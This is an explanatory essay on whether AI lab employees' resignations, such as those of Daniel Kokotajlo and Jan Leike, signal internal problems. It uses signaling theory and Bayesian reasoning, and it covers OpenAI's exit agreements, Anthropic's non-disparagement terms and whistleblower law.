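# Resignations from AI labs as costly signals of internal problems

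## What quitting at a price can tell an outsider

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Between 2024 and 2026, a number of their employees resigned and then warned the public about AI, their former employer, or both. Some gave up money or position to do it, and people often treat that sacrifice as a reason to believe the warning. This inference draws on the economic concept of a costly signal, an act that conveys information because people without the quality or belief in question would lose too much by imitating it.

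Outsiders need a signal because staff know things about a lab that the public does not, such as the results of unpublished tests and whether a scheduled safety review actually took place. Legislators, journalists and customers see little beyond what the company chooses to publish. They can't judge a warning from staff by its words alone, because someone with a grudge or a stake in a competitor could dishonestly say the same thing. So they look for something about the speaker that would be hard to fake. Giving up a fortune to leave seems like such a signal, though it is easy to misjudge how much the person actually gave up.

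### What a leaver keeps and loses

Much of the pay at an AI lab comes as equity, which can be shares, options to buy shares at a fixed price, or restricted stock units (promises to hand over shares later). Employees earn this equity gradually by staying. An employee who leaves normally keeps the equity already earned, called vested equity, but loses the unvested equity that the company promised for future service. Many contracts also set a vesting cliff, a minimum period of employment (commonly a year) before any equity vests.

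An engineer might join with a grant of 4,800 shares that vest monthly over four years, with a one-year cliff. If she quits after eleven months, she keeps none of them. If she quits a month later, she keeps 1,200. After thirty months she keeps 3,000 and loses 1,800, so a newspaper reporting that she gave up 4,800 shares would greatly overstate her loss.

The same confusion can affect figures for a whole company. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, *Anthropic's IPO* (Fore, 2026) put its employees' combined wealth at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each. *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) calculates such a total by valuing about 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion restricted stock units at the offer price of $83. The stock units make up about $85 billion, more than a third of the total, but none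 had yet met their service condition, so employees who quit on the day of the listing would ordinarily have lost theirs. Awards are also uneven, so the average doesn't show what any one leaver had at stake.

Employees who own shares can't always sell them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), no public market for the company's ordinary voting shares existed before the listing. Staff at a private company usually have to wait for a tender offer, an organised opportunity for shareholders to sell. Anthropic completed one in April 2026, and employees offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026). Many employees evidently preferred to keep their shares rather than sell them for cash.

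A listing does not let employees sell all their shares at once either. Companies commonly impose a lock-up, a period during which people may not sell shares they already own. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) explains that it often lasts several months. Anthropic's was looser. Trading began on November 19 (Anthropic, 2026), and Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock that day and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the first-day allowance also covered former employees. A lock-up delays a leaver's money without taking it away, and colleagues who stay have to wait too, so it adds little or nothing to the price of quitting.

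Departing employees may also sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising not to criticise the company. These agreements give people more to lose by speaking out, and they make silence hard to interpret. If nine people leave quietly and a tenth makes an accusation, an outsider cannot tell whether the nine saw nothing wrong or had signed an agreement.

The argument depends on a leaver's net cost, which is everything they give up minus the value of the next job and any other gains from leaving. Someone who loses 1,800 unvested shares and receives a joining grant of the same value from a rival has a net cost of roughly zero, however large the loss looks in a headline. This can easily happen in a lateral move, from one AI lab to a similar job at another.

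### Spence's model

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how an employer can tell good applicants from bad ones when it cannot observe ability before hiring and may not learn it for some time afterwards. Every applicant will claim to be able, but Spence argued that schooling can sort them, even if it teaches nothing useful for the job, as long as its total cost in money, time and psychological strain is lower for abler people.

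Suppose schooling costs an able worker 1 and a less able worker 3, and employers pay 2 more to anyone who has it. An able worker who buys schooling gains 1 overall, while a less able worker would lose 1. Only able workers therefore buy it, so employers can infer ability from a diploma.

Now let schooling cost both workers 1. Both of them buy it, the employer sees a diploma on every application, and the diploma reveals nothing. Raising the price for everyone does not help, since at a cost of 3 each neither worker buys. Nor is it enough for the costs merely to differ:

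| Cost to able worker | Cost to less able worker | Wage premium | Who buys schooling | Does schooling reveal ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Able worker only | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Both | No |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Neither | No |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Both | No |

An act works as a signal because of its differential cost, the gap between what it costs someone who has the quality or belief it is supposed to show and what it costs someone who does not. The reward for the act must also fall between those two costs.

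Spence's own example shows the same thing a little more generally. Less able workers produce 1 and abler workers produce 2, and each earns what the employer believes they produce. A quantity *y* of schooling costs the less able *y* and the abler *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The less able skip the schooling if 1 > 2 − *y\**, so *y\** must be above 1. The abler take it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, so *y\** must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly. But if the only amounts of schooling available were 1 and 3 units, no threshold would work, because 1 unit would not deter the less able and 3 would cost even the abler more than the extra pay. Spence also shows that a requirement everybody meets can persist indefinitely, even though it carries no information, if employers assume that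 anyone who doesn't meet it is less able.

The model applies fairly well to resignations. Quitting replaces schooling, and a belief, such as that the lab is behaving recklessly, replaces ability. Someone who holds that belief finds staying unpleasant, perhaps unbearable, which lowers the net cost of leaving. In an invented example, an employee who quits would lose unvested shares worth 10 and get a more modest job and some public attention, together worth 4. An employee who thinks the lab is doing fine has a net cost of 6 and stays. A worried colleague who would also value getting out at 8 has a net cost of −2 and leaves. The differential cost is 8, and because only the worried employee leaves, her departure is informative. If a rival instead offers each of them a job worth 12, the contented employee gains 2 by moving, so he leaves too. The differential cost is still 8, but an outsider can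 no longer tell which of them was worried.

In Spence's model, the sender need not intend to signal anything. Students may study purely for the higher pay, and an employee may likewise quit purely for peace of mind. The model also suggests that a signal's cost matters most when the sender acts too rarely to build a reputation. A forecaster who makes a hundred predictions a year acquires a track record, but hardly anyone resigns in protest often enough to have one, so outsiders have to judge by what the person gave up.

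Spence's signaling model fits resignations less well in one important respect, because outsiders seldom find out whether they read the signal correctly. In the model, an employer hires people, watches them work, and corrects its beliefs about what a diploma means. A lab's inner workings may stay hidden for years after someone quits over them, so the public can go on reading too much or too little into resignations.

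### Cheap talk

An accusation is what economists call cheap talk if the accuser sacrifices nothing to make it and the listener cannot verify it. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possibilities into brackets and, in effect, reports only which bracket the truth lies in.

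An employee might privately rate a lab's recklessness at 35 out of 100 and want regulators to respond somewhat more forcefully than they would choose to at 35. If regulators took numbers at face value, the employee would say 50. Regulators can work this out, so they discount the number, and exact figures become uninformative. They may still be able to trust a coarse distinction between "mostly fine" and "seriously unsafe", because an employee who thinks the lab is mostly fine does not want the response that "seriously unsafe" would bring.

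Crawford and Sobel found that communication is in one sense more informative when the sender's and receiver's preferences are more alike. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if their interests are identical, and talk is equivalent to babbling if their interests are directly opposed. A former employee and the public are probably between these extremes. Both would like to avoid a disaster, but the employee may also want vindication or a particular law.

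*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. A departing employee who publishes an internal document is close to verifiable disclosure. One who resigns and then describes the lab in general terms is in a mixed position, because the description is still cheap talk even though leaving was expensive. They could have chosen milder or harsher words at the same financial cost, unless a non-disparagement agreement or the threat of a lawsuit meant that their words could cost them money too.

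### Bayes' rule in odds form

Someone's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, from 0 to 100%. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a credence should move when evidence arrives, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a medical test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, this is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. The rule is then a single multiplication:

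new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that something is wrong inside a lab, which is odds of 0.25, then hears of a resignation with a likelihood ratio of 3. The new odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%.

Suppose that 20 of 100 labs have internal problems, and that in a given period 30% of those labs and 10% of the sound ones have a costly resignation. That makes 6 labs with problems and 8 sound ones, so 43% of the labs with such a resignation have problems. An outsider who learns of one should therefore more than double their credence that the lab has problems, from 20% to 43%, but the lab is still more likely to be sound. Of the 86 labs without such a resignation, 14 have problems, so seeing no resignation should lower the outsider's credence from 20% to about 16%.

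Two readers can agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still disagree about the lab, because their conclusions depend heavily on their starting estimates. With the same likelihood ratio of 3, someone who began with a 2% probability that the lab has internal problems ends near 6%, and someone who began at 60% ends near 82%.

When both workers in the schooling table get schooling, a diploma is equally likely from either, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and seeing a diploma should not change an observer's credences. When only the able worker gets schooling, there are no false positives, and a single diploma proves that its holder is able. Actual resignations fall between these extremes, and estimating where requires evidence about what particular people gave up and who else would have done the same.

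### Sincere, right, and at fault

A likelihood ratio applies to a specific claim, but people tend to draw three conclusions from a resignation at once: that the person leaving is sincere, that they are right, and that the lab is at fault.

Spence's mechanism bears most directly on sincerity. A person who did not believe the warning would have had little reason to give up money to make it. Sincerity is still uncertain, because people also quit out of exhaustion or after a quarrel with a manager and then give a nobler reason. An employee with a very large vested holding may also barely notice losing a smaller unvested one, so forfeiting a sum that looks enormous to a newspaper reader could be weak evidence of conviction.

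The money a leaver gives up is much weaker evidence that they are right than that they are sincere, because someone who is sincerely mistaken is just as willing to give it up. Suppose that only sincere believers quit, and that at a faulty lab 3 in 10 employees come to believe there are serious problems, against 1 in 10 at a sound lab. If believers at both labs are equally ready to leave, any one employee's resignation is three times as likely at the faulty lab (a likelihood ratio of 3), whether the employee forfeits $100,000 or $10 million. A larger sacrifice can remove doubts about motive, but after that an outsider learns more by asking what the leaver could see, how specific the complaint is, and whether colleagues with the same access agree.

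An employee who resigns can be right about something without the lab in particular being at fault. An internal problem here means a fault in a lab's own conduct or safety practice that outsiders cannot readily see, such as skipping a promised test or burying an unwelcome result. Disagreement with a strategy the lab has made public does not count. For example, a company may say openly that it plans to build the most powerful systems so that it has a say in how the technology develops, and an employee may come to think this is a terrible plan. General fear of AI does not count either, because a person who concludes that nobody should be building such systems would have had to leave any lab that did.

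Resignation letters often mix reports of internal problems with arguments about strategy or about AI in general. It helps to ask whether the complaint would apply equally well to the lab's competitors, and whether an attentive reader of the company's public documents could have written it. If the answer to both is yes, the letter probably reports no internal problem, however much the writer gave up by quitting. The complaint may still be correct, but an outsider can judge the argument on its merits and has much less need to rely on the person who made it.

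## Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024: refusing OpenAI's exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and the company asked him to forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign OpenAI's standard paperwork for departing staff. He believed that refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth, but he ultimately kept the money.

### Why he left

Kokotajlo has written that he joined OpenAI hoping it would invest much more in safety research as its systems grew more capable, and that it never did. In his job before OpenAI, he had predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a program that can do anything a human can) might arrive in 2050. By June 2024, he put a 50% chance on its arriving by 2027. He also put a 70% chance on advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, according to the New York Times.

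Beliefs like these would give someone a reason to leave any leading lab, so an outsider can learn little from them about OpenAI in particular. Kokotajlo also made a much more specific complaint involving the "deployment safety board", which OpenAI and Microsoft ran jointly to review new models for major risks before public release. He said that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did this without the board's approval. He said that when the board learned of the tests, through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, it did nothing to stop a wider release. A Microsoft spokesperson disputed the account when the story ran, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models.

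If the claim is true, it describes an internal problem in the strict sense, because outsiders could not see whether the review took place. The claim is partly second-hand, but investigators could check it against records, and its truth doesn't depend on how much Kokotajlo gave up.

In 2023 Kokotajlo told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against risks. By his account, Altman agreed but little changed. In a farewell email to his team, Kokotajlo wrote that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

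### How the exit agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, a form of equity that entitled them to a share of future profits. For many employees, the units were worth more than their salary. The paperwork they signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their units. Few of them seem to have given this requirement much thought. A general release is normally a routine document in which two parties waive legal claims against each other.

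The agreement OpenAI gave departing employees was far broader. Kelsey Piper of Vox published the paperwork in *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), a few days after breaking the story. In its separation letter, OpenAI told people with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep those units. Employees had already earned them, so the company was threatening to take back compensation. A California employment lawyer told Piper that such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

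Some people had much less than 60 days. In two cases Piper reviewed, the documents expired after a week. One departing employee asked for another week to look for legal advice, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and got a reminder that not signing could affect their equity.

Those who signed promised never to disparage OpenAI to anyone. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) quotes two further terms. Signatories had to keep the agreement confidential "now and forever", so they could not explain why they had gone quiet. They also accepted liability for all the damages OpenAI might incur if they broke their promises. Because this liability had no upper limit, a critical blog post could in principle have cost its author more than they owned. A court might well have refused to enforce this, and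 Beth Barnes, a former employee who signed, later got legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to hold up. But someone with a week to decide and millions of dollars at stake could not safely rely on that.

When one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped warning him that it could cancel his units and told him instead that he would not be eligible for future tender offers. Staff had no other practical way to sell their units, so exclusion could leave someone with a fortune on paper that they couldn't spend. Threatening exclusion instead of cancellation also let OpenAI keep saying, truthfully, that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

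The founding documents of the holding company that managed the units also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero and gave it complete discretion over who took part in tender offers. According to CNBC reporting reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024), OpenAI could also buy out a former employee at any time for "fair market value". This alarmed former staff because each time they received units, they had to send the US tax authority a form valuing them at $0. OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell at that price.

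### What he stood to lose, and what he lost

Kokotajlo and his wife thought hard about the offer and decided his freedom to speak up later was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical. The company accepted his decision, and they parted ways.

Kokotajlo wrote in an online comment that he wasn't sure how to value the equity, but that it "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". He confirmed to a reader that he meant 85% of the total including the equity. He later gave the New York Times a figure of roughly $1.7 million, while TIME (2024) put it at about $2 million. If the equity was worth $1.7 million and made up 85% of the family's net worth, they had about $2 million in all and expected to be left with about $300,000. He told well-wishers that his family was doing fine and not to worry.

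In May 2024 Kokotajlo confirmed that he still had the equity. OpenAI says it never cancelled any, though some people have described it as restoring his. The dates fit OpenAI's account. He left in April, so his 60 days would have run out at the end of May at the earliest, and OpenAI publicly dropped the threat before then.

### The apology and the signatures

Vox's first story appeared on Friday, May 17, 2024, the same week that Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's long-term safety team, resigned. Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. He also wrote about the threats to departing employees: "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about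 a month earlier.

Piper then published the signed documents. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, had signed the separation letter containing the 60-day threat. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the holding company's founding documents on April 10, 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his.

Gizmodo took this to suggest that Altman knew, but the evidence is weaker than that, since chief executives sign long legal documents they haven't read closely. It does establish that he had the chance to know and was formally responsible. Kwon's position looks harder to defend, because the threat was one plain sentence in a letter with his name at the bottom. The timing is also a problem, because Lightcap signed exit documents with similar language as late as April 29, 2024, around when the company had supposedly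 caught the mistake. When Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the founding documents without Altman's knowledge, Kwon replied with an apology that did not directly answer her.

The exit agreement is probably the best-documented internal problem in the Kokotajlo affair, although it concerns how OpenAI treated its staff, not how it tested its models. Outsiders could not see the problem because everyone who signed had promised to hide it. Lawrence Lessig, Kokotajlo's lawyer, says much of it came to light because Kokotajlo was willing to give up the money. If so, the refusal did more for the public by helping to get documents published than by showing how strongly he felt. Readers could inspect the 60-day letter without forming any view of his character.

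### How far the reversal went

On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and to release people who had already signed, except where the clause was mutual. The exception probably matters most for senior people who negotiated their own terms.

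The release had possible gaps. Some of the emails said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. William Saunders, who had worked on the long-term safety team, assumed that this covered the secrecy clause too, but Mowshowitz thought that not intending to enforce the agreement was very different from revoking it. Barnes noted that, under the original terms, any change had to be in a written document signed by both parties. Jeremy Schlatter's email freed him from the ban on criticism but did not lift the secrecy clause, so he worried that he couldn't say he had ever been under the ban. He asked OpenAI's personnel department for permission and got it. Piper, who heard from many former staff, was nevertheless confident that OpenAI had released the great majority.

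OpenAI gave up less of its control over equity sales. CNBC found at least two tender offers in which former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, compared with $10 million for current employees. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. The statement did not address who would be allowed to take part. When US senators later asked OpenAI to give up the power to exclude people from tender offers, it answered by repeating that it would not cancel vested equity.

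Departing employees do seem to speak more freely now. Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*, interviewed Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. The morning after announcing his departure, Ho publicly advised his former colleagues to sell their shares when they could, saying the leading labs were overvalued. He held about $700,000 in vested shares that he could not sell until after OpenAI's stock market listing and a lock-up period. He had a reason to keep quiet because his comments could lower the share price, but he faced no threat of having his shares confiscated.

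### What the refusal is evidence of

It is tempting to say that Kokotajlo gave up 85% of his family's wealth to leave OpenAI. He didn't need to. He could have quit, signed and kept everything that had vested:

| Choice | Vested units | Free to criticise OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Quit and sign | Keep | No |
| Quit and refuse | Expect to lose | Yes, without revealing secrets |

By quitting, he lost his salary and any units that hadn't vested, as every leaver does. (Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026 before any of his equity had vested, lost it all by leaving, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).) But the $1.7 million was the price of refusing to sign, which moved him from the first row of the table to the second and left him free to criticise OpenAI. His refusal is therefore strong evidence that he wanted that freedom very badly, but weaker evidence about what was happening inside the company.

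His own explanation supports this reading. He wrote that he wanted to retain his ability to criticise the company in future, that he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say, and that he was a bit scared of media attention. He was paying to keep the option of speaking out later. Even then he would not be completely free to speak, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

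People can want the freedom to criticise a company without having seen anything terrible there. Kokotajlo objected to the policy on principle, and someone with the same principles might have refused to sign at a well-run company. This freedom also matters more in some careers than in others. One commenter argued at the time that a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably disqualify someone from leadership in AI safety, and especially from policy work. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI, and a secret promise never to criticise OpenAI would have been a serious handicap there. To the extent that he expected to do work like this, his net loss from refusing was smaller than the value of the units.

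Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 60% of the people who leave a lab with serious internal problems care strongly about being free to criticise it, compared with 30% at a sound lab, where some leavers still have principles or grudges. Suppose also that 2% of those who care will give up their equity for that freedom, but only 0.02% of everyone else will. Someone who cares is then 100 times as likely to refuse as someone who doesn't, so an outsider can be nearly certain that a person who refuses wants to be free to criticise the lab. But about 1.21% of all leavers refuse at the troubled lab and about 0.61% at the sound one, so the likelihood ratio for an internal problem is only about 2.

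Kokotajlo's wish to criticise OpenAI arguably came from his two years inside the company, so it is some evidence of problems there. That is why the ratio in the example is 2 and not 1. To justify a higher ratio, an outsider would need a reason to think that people at sound labs rarely want to criticise their employer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of OpenAI's safety staff, faced a similar choice after OpenAI fired him in 2024. By his account, as Mowshowitz summarises it, the firing came just before his vesting cliff, with close to $1 million of equity at stake. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents, and he refused. Because he didn't choose to leave, his departure isn't evidence of his beliefs, but his refusal is the same kind of evidence as Kokotajlo's. The terms differed in that OpenAI was offering Aschenbrenner equity he would not otherwise have had, while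 Kokotajlo had to sign to keep equity he already owned.

### Expected and realised cost

Kokotajlo's refusal could still be a meaningful signal even if he kept his equity. The relevant cost is the one he expected when he refused, because his choice could only reflect what he expected at the time.

Kokotajlo's expected loss was the value of the units multiplied by the probability he gave to losing them. At 90%, a $1.7 million holding gives an expected loss of $1.53 million. At 10% it gives $170,000, which is still a lot of money for his family but a much less striking sacrifice. He has said it was clear to him, from the paperwork and his communications with OpenAI, that he would lose the equity after 60 days. That suggests he put the probability near the top of this range.

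Kokotajlo had little way of knowing whether OpenAI would really take his vested equity if he didn't sign. OpenAI says that it never took vested equity, even from people who didn't sign, but it told departing employees the opposite in its letters, and the secrecy clause discouraged them from comparing notes. He probably wasn't counting on a public outcry to get his money back either, since the outcry came after Vox's reporting and he was nervous about journalists.

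A better reason to reduce the estimate is that the $1.7 million Kokotajlo stood to lose by not signing was in OpenAI units rather than cash. He could sell them only when OpenAI held a tender offer and let him take part, and the company capped how much profit they could pay. His expected loss was therefore probably well below $1.7 million, though still most of what his family had.

The same reasoning applies when a sacrifice turns out larger than anyone expected. Imagine an engineer who quits and forfeits unvested shares that she thinks are worth $100,000. Three years later the company goes public, and those shares would have been worth $5 million. Her decision shows only that her beliefs were worth more than $100,000 to her, though newspapers may say that she gave up $5 million for them.

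After OpenAI reversed course and publicly promised that nobody would lose their vested units for refusing to sign, people with no strong feelings could refuse too. An OpenAI employee who declined to sign a similar document in 2025 would therefore have sent a much weaker signal than Kokotajlo did, even if they had used the same words and held the same number of units.

### Silence under a gag

Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024. He announced it online with a description of some of his work there, and when someone asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment". Readers couldn't tell whether he had a private reason, nothing of interest to report, or a contract that stopped him from answering. In June, after OpenAI had begun releasing people from such restrictions, he told the New York Times that he had not signed up for an attitude of putting things out into the world and fixing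 them afterwards. He evidently had a criticism that outsiders couldn't hear in February.

Silence from departing employees would ordinarily give an outsider some evidence that a lab is sound. Suppose someone leaving a troubled lab has a 40% chance of criticising it in public, and someone leaving a sound lab has a 5% chance. If five people leave and all keep quiet, each silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. Treating the five as independent, the combined ratio is about 0.10, so an outsider who began with a 20% credence that the lab has internal problems should drop to about 2.5%.

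If nine in ten leavers have signed a lifetime promise not to criticise, and keep it, the chances of hearing criticism from any one leaver fall to 4% and 0.5%. The combined likelihood ratio for five silences is then about 0.84. This lowers the outsider's credence only from 20% to about 17%, so the promises remove almost all the reassurance that silence would otherwise give.

Before May 2024, most people did not know that a non-disparagement agreement might explain a former OpenAI employee's silence, because a secrecy clause hid the agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* makes this complaint and estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. Some of them went on to work in AI policy or safety evaluation, where the public relies on them to judge companies like OpenAI. The agreement also skewed what outsiders heard, since former staff could praise OpenAI freely but had to keep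 their complaints private.

The post proposed a remedy modelled on the "warrant canary". Some internet companies state on their websites that they have never received a secret government demand for customer data. If one arrives, they remove the statement, so readers can infer what happened without the company breaking the law. Similarly, former OpenAI staff who were free to speak would say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others more conspicuous. Only five people had publicly reported their release when the post appeared, but that doesn't show that everyone else was still bound. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had received a release, thought that most people didn't want to attach themselves to a controversy or had no wish to criticise their old employer.

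Even without a non-disparagement clause, a former employee's silence isn't fully informative. Barnes, who runs METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She thought other pressures did more to suppress criticism of labs. Ordinary confidentiality agreements cover nearly everything a person saw at work. Labs can also respond informally, such as by being less keen to collaborate or by making life harder for a critic's friends who still work there. And many researchers want people to see them as neutral experts.

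In June 2024, Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter, often called the "right to warn" letter, which thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed. The four who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names, a sign that they feared retaliation. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic, signed under his own name and explained that he had nothing to warn about at either company, so a signature was not in itself an accusation.

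### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, and that summer a critic accused it of hiding them in the same way. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, replied in an online comment that Anthropic had never tied such an agreement to vested equity, but had included one by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had begun removing the terms on June 1 because using them routinely conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against a person raising safety concerns.

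McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signatories could disclose them. The critic called this a straightforward lie, and a former employee confirmed that his agreement had very explicitly forbidden him to mention it. Anthropic then said it was not denying having offered such confidential agreements. It released that former employee from his entire agreement. For others, it promised not to enforce the agreements over safety concerns, but it was less clear what would happen to someone who criticised the company about something else.

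Keeping the freedom to criticise the company meant giving up far less money at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Someone who turned down a severance agreement at Anthropic would typically have lost a few weeks' or months' pay that they had not yet earned, while Kokotajlo expected to lose years of pay he had already earned. Severance also goes mostly to people who are dismissed, and one person who left Anthropic in 2023 said it had never offered him such an agreement. So silence from people who resigned was probably somewhat more informative at Anthropic than at OpenAI. But when someone at Anthropic did sign, the secrecy clause misled outsiders just as badly as OpenAI's did.

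### What the law protects

Lessig, who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees for free, argued that existing whistleblower law didn't fit their situation. That law typically protects people who report illegal activity, but much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal. For example, a lab that breaks its own voluntary safety promise may not be breaking the law.

The "right to warn" letter asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risk, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and tolerate open criticism. The most contested request was that companies not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought this would let safety staff disclose whatever they liked, and that product teams would stop inviting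 them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Hilton argued that employees need some recourse if a company breaks its commitments, and that without it the public can't tell whether those commitments mean anything.

California partly addressed this in September 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Under the Act, developers of the most advanced models may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting dangers, or retaliate against those who do. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken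 the Act. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

The Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An employee who finds that a lab skipped a review promised in its framework may now have a legal violation to report, which was not the case when Kokotajlo heard about the Bing tests.

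The protection, however, covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a forecaster like Kokotajlo might not qualify. It applies only to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. SB 53 does not protect someone who takes the same information to a newspaper, and it does not generally forbid a company to pay departing employees for a promise not to criticise it in public.

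A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees across the country who report AI dangers to the authorities. But Kokotajlo was willing to give up money for the right to criticise OpenAI in public, and departing employees still depend mainly on their contracts and the companies' promises for that right.

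## Jan Leike, 2024: criticising OpenAI and joining a rival

Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control a future AI smarter than all humans combined, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike left in May 2024, a month after Kokotajlo, and publicly accused OpenAI of neglecting safety. Less than two weeks later he announced he was joining Anthropic to do similar work, so he may have given up very little by leaving.

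### What he said

Leike's last day was Thursday, May 16, according to Editor & Publisher. The next day he explained why he had left in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his best-known line, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

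He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). His most specific complaint was that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power its research needed. He wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months.

Much of this is disagreement with strategy. OpenAI was releasing products quickly and publicly, so anyone could judge whether that was wise. But breaking the 20% promise would be an internal problem, because outsiders who knew about the promise couldn't see whether OpenAI was keeping it.

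Sutskever announced his own departure the same week and said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". His statement seems to contradict Leike's, but people have reasons to be polite when they leave. Sutskever was also badly placed to judge how OpenAI had recently treated the team, because people familiar with the team told Fortune that he played no part in directing it after November 2023, when he voted to fire Sam Altman.

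### The missing compute

Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who all said the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. The sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to requests for comment.

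Five of the sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. One disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague. The company had pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date "over the next four years". One source told Kahn that nobody explained to the team how to calculate this. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

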